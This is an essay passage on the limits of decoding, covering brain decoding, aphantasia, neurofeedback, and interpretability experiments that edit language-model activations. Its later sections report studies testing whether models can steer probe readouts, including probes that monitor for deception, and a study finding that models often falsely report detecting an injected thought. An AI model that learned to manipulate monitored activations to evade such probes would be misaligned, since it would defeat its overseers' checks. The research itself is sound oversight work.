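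Weiskopf, in *What Decoding Can't Do*, separates two conclusions that decoding studies often conflate. The predictive conclusion is that some activity reliably indicates a mental process, and the functional conclusion is that the activity helps carry out that process. In one study, researchers could decode the processing of rewards and punishments from 30 percent of all voxels, spread over nearly every major part of the brain, but it's unlikely that all of these areas are responsible for that processing. A speech device needs only the predictive conclusion, since it works as long as it produces the right words.

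### Linking the decoder to behaviour

The best reply to Ritchie and colleagues is that information that predicts behaviour is probably being used. In an experiment they describe, people had to tell shapes apart, and researchers could decode the shape category from two visual regions. In the lateral occipital cortex, which is involved in recognising objects, decoding worked only on trials that people got right. The early visual areas showed no such difference. This suggests that people's answers depended on the information in the lateral occipital cortex but perhaps not on the information in the early visual areas.

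Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence but consider it insufficient. A region might carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses, or that other regions have to convert into another format first. They ask for a psychological model of how the activity leads to the behaviour, which then has to make correct predictions. One such model predicts that decisions are slower when the evidence is close to the boundary between two categories. For a linear decoder, the distance of an activity pattern $x$ from the boundary is

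$$\text{distance} = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

In studies with fMRI and MEG, people did categorise objects faster when their brain activity was further from the decoder's boundary.

This is better evidence than accuracy alone, but it is still a correlation. A clear photograph could push the activity in one region far from the boundary and also speed up the response, even if the response depended entirely on another region. To rule this out, a researcher has to change the activity without changing the photograph.

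### Decoding from people who cannot picture things

Even a strong link between decoded content and behaviour is little evidence about experience. In the aphantasia experiment mentioned earlier (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*), researchers could decode from V1 what people were trying to imagine, although the people could form no mental image. The interpretation of this result is disputed. *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), a press release from UNSW, one of the universities involved, suggests that people with aphantasia may produce images that stay unconscious.

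Scholz, Monzel and Liu disagree in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*. They argue that activity should count as imagery, conscious or unconscious, only if it resembles the patterns from seeing. In people with aphantasia, it did not. This is the safer reading, because the decoder showed that V1 contained information about what the person was trying to imagine, but that information need not have been in the form of a picture.

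Such information may still be useful. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* compared people with strong and weak imagery as they briefly held pictures in memory. The researchers could reconstruct the remembered pictures equally well in both groups. The decodable information also closely matched how precisely people remembered, even in people with no imagery at all. *Aphantasia* tested four people, three of whom had aphantasia, on a version of Harrison and Tong's memory task, and the researchers could also decode the remembered orientations. So people may be able to use signals in the visual cortex to do a visual memory task without seeing anything in their mind's eye.

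### What intervention adds

In a decoding study, the trials on which a decoder outputs "lime" usually differ from the others in more than one way. The prompt or picture was different, and it may have influenced the behaviour by a separate route. An intervention sets the content directly and leaves the input alone. In the notation of causal inference, a decoding study estimates the first of these probabilities and an intervention the second:

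$$P(\text{says "lime"} \mid \text{lime decoded}) \qquad P(\text{says "lime"} \mid do(\text{lime}))$$

If the prompt affects the answer through a route that bypasses the decoded activity, the decoded content can predict the answer well even when setting that content has no effect.

In healthy people, the main tool is transcranial magnetic stimulation, which disrupts brain activity with a magnetic pulse through the skull. *Visual imagination can influence visual perception* cites evidence that disrupting the visual cortex this way affects both seeing and imagining. According to *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, a stimulation study by Kosslyn and colleagues found that early visual cortex plays a causal role in imagery, but others have argued that the left fusiform gyrus, a region further along the visual pathway, matters more. It is also possible that the brain uses early visual cortex for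 only some imagery tasks.

A magnetic pulse affects a whole patch of cortex, including neurons tuned to every orientation and to many other features. It can show that imagery depends on the patch, but not that imagery depends on the pattern the decoder found. Brain damage is even less selective, because researchers do not choose its location and the brain may reorganise afterwards. Nobody can replace the pattern for an imagined lime with the one for a tangerine and leave the rest of a person's brain activity unchanged.

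Researchers can remove, or ablate, individual units in an artificial network. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) tested whether the units that probes identify as most important really are. In four image-recognition networks, removing units that responded very selectively to particular classes caused only small drops in performance, and only in some cases. The units that probes picked out overlapped weakly with those whose removal did the most damage. Combining units' selectivity with their average activity better predicted the effect of removing groups of them.

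If removing a unit has little effect, the system may still use that unit. Suppose ten units each output +1 for a lime and −1 for a tangerine, and the next layer identifies the fruit from the sign of their sum. For a lime, removing one unit lowers the sum from 10 to 9, so the answer stays the same even though the layer uses all ten. The answer would also stay the same if none of the units were connected to the next layer. Removing all ten together would distinguish the two cases.

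### Swapping soccer for rugby

Researchers can make far more specific changes than this in a language model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they told Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before Claude answered "Soccer". They then ran the model again and replaced soccer with rugby in its activations.

Each word has a J-lens vector, which is the direction the J-lens uses to score that word. Let the columns of $V$ be the vectors for the two sports. The researchers calculated how much of each the activation $h$ contained, exchanged the two amounts, and put the result back:

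$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, computes how much of each vector the activation contains, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If the activation contained 5 units of soccer and 1 of rugby, the edit would subtract 4 units of the soccer vector and add 4 of the rugby vector. The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same. After the swap, the model answered that it had thought of rugby.

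This is not very surprising, because J-lens vectors are defined by their average effect on what the model says. The researchers therefore repeated the test with ordinary concept vectors. They split each vector into the part that a combination of 16 J-lens vectors could reproduce and the part left over. The first part contained only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. They made every edit the same size and counted how often the new item reached the model's five most likely answers, using only items that had not been in the top ten beforehand:

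| What the researchers swapped | New item reached the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| The J-lens part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

Even the 5 percent seems to depend on the J-lens directions. Later layers might have used the leftover part to work out the concept again and write it back into those directions. The leftover part had no effect when the researchers held the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values throughout the network.

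So a small part of a concept's representation largely determines whether the model can report the concept. A probe could decode the concept from the other 93 percent, perhaps perfectly, even though the information there has almost no influence on the report.

Two facts limit what the difference between 59 and 5 percent shows. First, a part with 6 to 7 percent of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the rest of the vector, but the experiment made the edits equal in size. The percentages therefore compare the directions at equal strength, not at the strengths normally present. Second, the leftover part is what remains after removing directions that tend to make the model say the word, so we would expect it to have little effect on whether the model says it. The experiment still shows that the leftover part has no strong alternative route to the report, a route that the average effects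 behind the J-lens could have missed.

A second test is less open to the objection that a J-lens vector just pushes the model to say a word. The researchers added the vector for "lightning" while the model read a prompt saying that someone might have implanted a thought. The model did not say "lightning" until it reached the point in its answer where it named the thought. The leftover part of a concept vector rarely produced a report, even at several times the strength. The model's claim to have detected an implanted thought is more doubtful. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used a prompt to push four open-weight models towards a concept without injecting anything, and the models often still reported an injection.

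An edit that changes a model's reports may not change its other behaviour. As described earlier, swapping numbers in the J-lens changed Claude's answers about line length but not where it broke its lines. When its J-lens content was suppressed, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. To learn whether decoded content affects a particular behaviour, researchers therefore have to measure that behaviour after the edit.

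In one case, J-lens content affected a model's behaviour beyond its reports. The researchers trained the model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in the J-lens. Removing the directions for those words largely undid the improvement.

Even a successful edit shows only what happens when the content is changed, and it can push activations into states that never occur naturally. Adding rugby may make the model say "rugby" even if it normally arrives at its answers in another way. Removing soccer when the model has chosen it, and checking whether the answer changes, would test whether the model normally depends on that content. A swap removes soccer and adds rugby at once, so it cannot show which change altered the answer.

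### People who learn to move the readout

In the examples so far, the experimenter made the changes, but people can also change what a decoder reads from their own brains. For example, participants made a story decoder fail by silently naming animals. In neurofeedback, people deliberately change their brain activity while seeing a measure of it.

*On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons* describes an experiment on patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The patients looked at a blend of two images, such as Bill Clinton and George Bush, and tried to bring out one of them by thinking about it, while the firing of their own neurons controlled the picture. According to UCLA Health's *Mind over matter*, the 12 patients could alter the image by thought alone.

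Attention can also shift a decoder's output between two overlapping gratings, but here the patients' thoughts overrode what was on the screen. In Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought*, Christof Koch, one of the researchers, says that thinking of Clinton excited the neurons for Clinton and suppressed those for Bush, while leaving the vast majority of cells for other people and concepts unaffected. The electrodes sampled only a tiny share of those other cells, so his claim about them is partly an inference.

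Unlike these patients, participants in decoded neurofeedback don't know what to think about. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. The participant sees a face and a circle, and has to make the circle as large as possible. The circle's size depends on how closely the participant's brain activity matches a pattern that a classifier has learned, such as the pattern for faces the participant likes. The participant isn't told this and has to find out by trial and error what makes the circle grow. After training, the researchers check whether the participant now rates the faces as more attractive.

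The last step makes neurofeedback a test of whether the brain uses the pattern. If people learn to produce the pattern and their ratings change, the pattern may have caused the change. This is weaker evidence than editing the pattern directly, because people may have found a strategy that affects the pattern and the ratings separately.

Learning can also make a decoder work better. Bhadra, Giraud and Marchesotti (2025), in *Learning to operate an imagined speech Brain-Computer Interface*, trained 15 people for five days to imagine repeating one of two syllables, "fo" or "gi", while a classifier read their EEG. A battery on the screen filled when the classifier's output moved towards the correct syllable and emptied when it moved away. Control improved on average, though some people did not improve. The researchers fitted a new classifier at the start of each day, so people were not just learning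 the quirks of one decoder. They may have learned to produce signals that were easier to tell apart.

A second group of ten participants got feedback that did not consistently follow the classifier's output. Bhadra and colleagues compared the groups and concluded that learning requires continuous feedback. But the second group also heard a metronome that set the pace of their imagined syllables, so the feedback was not the only difference.

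### Neurofeedback for language models

Language models can strengthen a concept in their activations when an instruction names it and tells them to think about it. Neurofeedback tests whether a model can change a readout without being given the concept's name, using only a score or label computed from its activations.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, showed models up to 256 sentences about moral and immoral acts. Each sentence had a label of 0 or 1, based on the model's own activations along a chosen direction as it processed the sentence. They then told the model to imitate one of the labels, and its activations moved towards that label when it wrote a new sentence. The effect was strongest along the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and stronger along high-variance directions than low-variance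 ones.

A model could do this without any access to its activations. If the sentences labelled 1 are about helping people, the model can write another sentence about helping people, and the words will produce the right activations. Singh and colleagues found evidence for this in a related task, where the model had to predict the label of a new sentence. On one set of labels, simple classifiers given only the input, before any of the model's layers had processed it, did at least as well as the model. When the labels came from a probe trained on shuffled moral judgements, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label. Models may be able to access only meaningful directions, but then this task cannot distinguish such access from reading the text.

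Ji-An and colleagues had already tried a version in which, after the instruction to imitate a label, they inserted a random sentence as the model's response instead of letting the model write its own. The effect was still there but much smaller. Aoki and colleagues point out that the labelled examples still showed the model what kind of sentence was required. The model might have been preparing to write something moral, and its activations could have reflected this plan even after the researchers replaced its words.

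They therefore removed the examples. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, and after each turn it saw only a score from 0 to 100, which it had to maximise. They did not tell the model that the score came from a probe for sentiment, morality or truth. Positive activations raised the score in one condition, negative activations raised it in another, and the score was random in a third.

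The random condition was necessary because the probe's output rose over the session in all three conditions of the sentiment test. A researcher who had only rewarded positive activations might have mistaken this drift for control. Aoki and colleagues compared the two reward conditions in 120 tests, half of which used the model's own rating of the sentence instead of the probe. They found a significant difference in the right direction in 45 tests, but the differences were small and inconsistent. Sentiment accounted for 24 of the 45, and one model, Qwen3-8B, accounted for 19. Aoki and colleagues concluded that the models had no reliable control.

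Forty-five significant results are too many to be due to chance, even though neighbouring layers give similar results. But something other than control could explain them. As the probe's output drifted upwards, the scores rose in one condition and fell in the other. A run of high scores may make the context more positive, as praise would, and this would especially affect a sentiment probe.

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, noted that failure with a fixed sentence did not prove that the earlier success came from choosing the right words. They tested this by having one model write the sentences and computing the score from another model's activations. The writing model received the same scores as before but had no access to the activations behind them. If a model can use access to its own activations,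 it should move its own score further than an equally skilled outside model can.

They used 42 scores, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text. Five models each wrote for themselves and for the other four. To allow for differences in skill, the researchers fitted the effect of writer $W$ on subject $S$ as a sum:

$$\text{effect}(W \to S) \approx m + a_W + b_S$$

$m$ is the average effect, $a_W$ is the writer's skill, and $b_S$ is how easily the subject's scores move. The fit used only pairs of different models. If it gives $m = 8$ and, for one model, $a = 10$ and $b = 2$, it predicts that this model will move its own scores by 20 points. A larger shift would suggest that the model used its access.

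After 20 turns, Gemma 4 31B had moved its own scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. But both moved the other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model did significantly better on itself than the fit predicted. So even scores that are hard to guess from the text can be learned from a few turns of feedback.

A model could still change how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it, and this comparison would not detect that. Baldelli and colleagues therefore also ran a fixed-sentence test on ten open-weight models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. They supplied the same sentence as the model's reply for 30 turns and told the model either to raise the score or to lower it. For each instruction, they subtracted the result with random scores from the result with real ones, then compared the two:

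$$D = (\text{real} - \text{random})_{\text{raise}} - (\text{real} - \text{random})_{\text{lower}}$$

For example, if real scores increase the readout by 3 points under both instructions, $D$ is zero. If they increase it by 3 points under "raise" and 2 under "lower", $D$ is 1. The scoring rule is the same under both instructions, whereas the test by Aoki and colleagues reversed it.

Seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero. The other three showed small effects of 1.8 points (Qwen3.5-27B), 1.1 points (Qwen3.6-27B) and 0.4 points (Gemma 4 31B). On this scale, 100 points is the distance between the 1st and 99th percentiles of ordinary sentences. Each effect is the difference in the readout between two instructions, so if Qwen3.5-27B responded equally to both, its readout moved by only 0.9 points each way. In a similar test with probes that monitor for concepts such as deception, control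 was also small and rare.

But the 1.8-point shift is an average over all 42 scores. A shift of 76 points in one score and none in the others would give the same average, so the average does not show whether a model has weak control over many directions or strong control over a few. Baldelli and colleagues also could not rule out that random scores affect a model differently when it is trying to raise the score than when it is trying to lower it.

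The human experiments gave participants more chance to learn than the language models had. Users of the speech interface trained for 12 to 13 hours over five days, long enough for lasting changes in the brain. The language models had at most a few dozen turns of feedback, and their weights did not change. Telling the models how the score was computed made no difference to the two Qwen models, perhaps because most of the scores had no simple meaning. A patient trying to bring out Clinton's face can think of Clinton, but no obvious thought moves a model's activations along an arbitrary direction.
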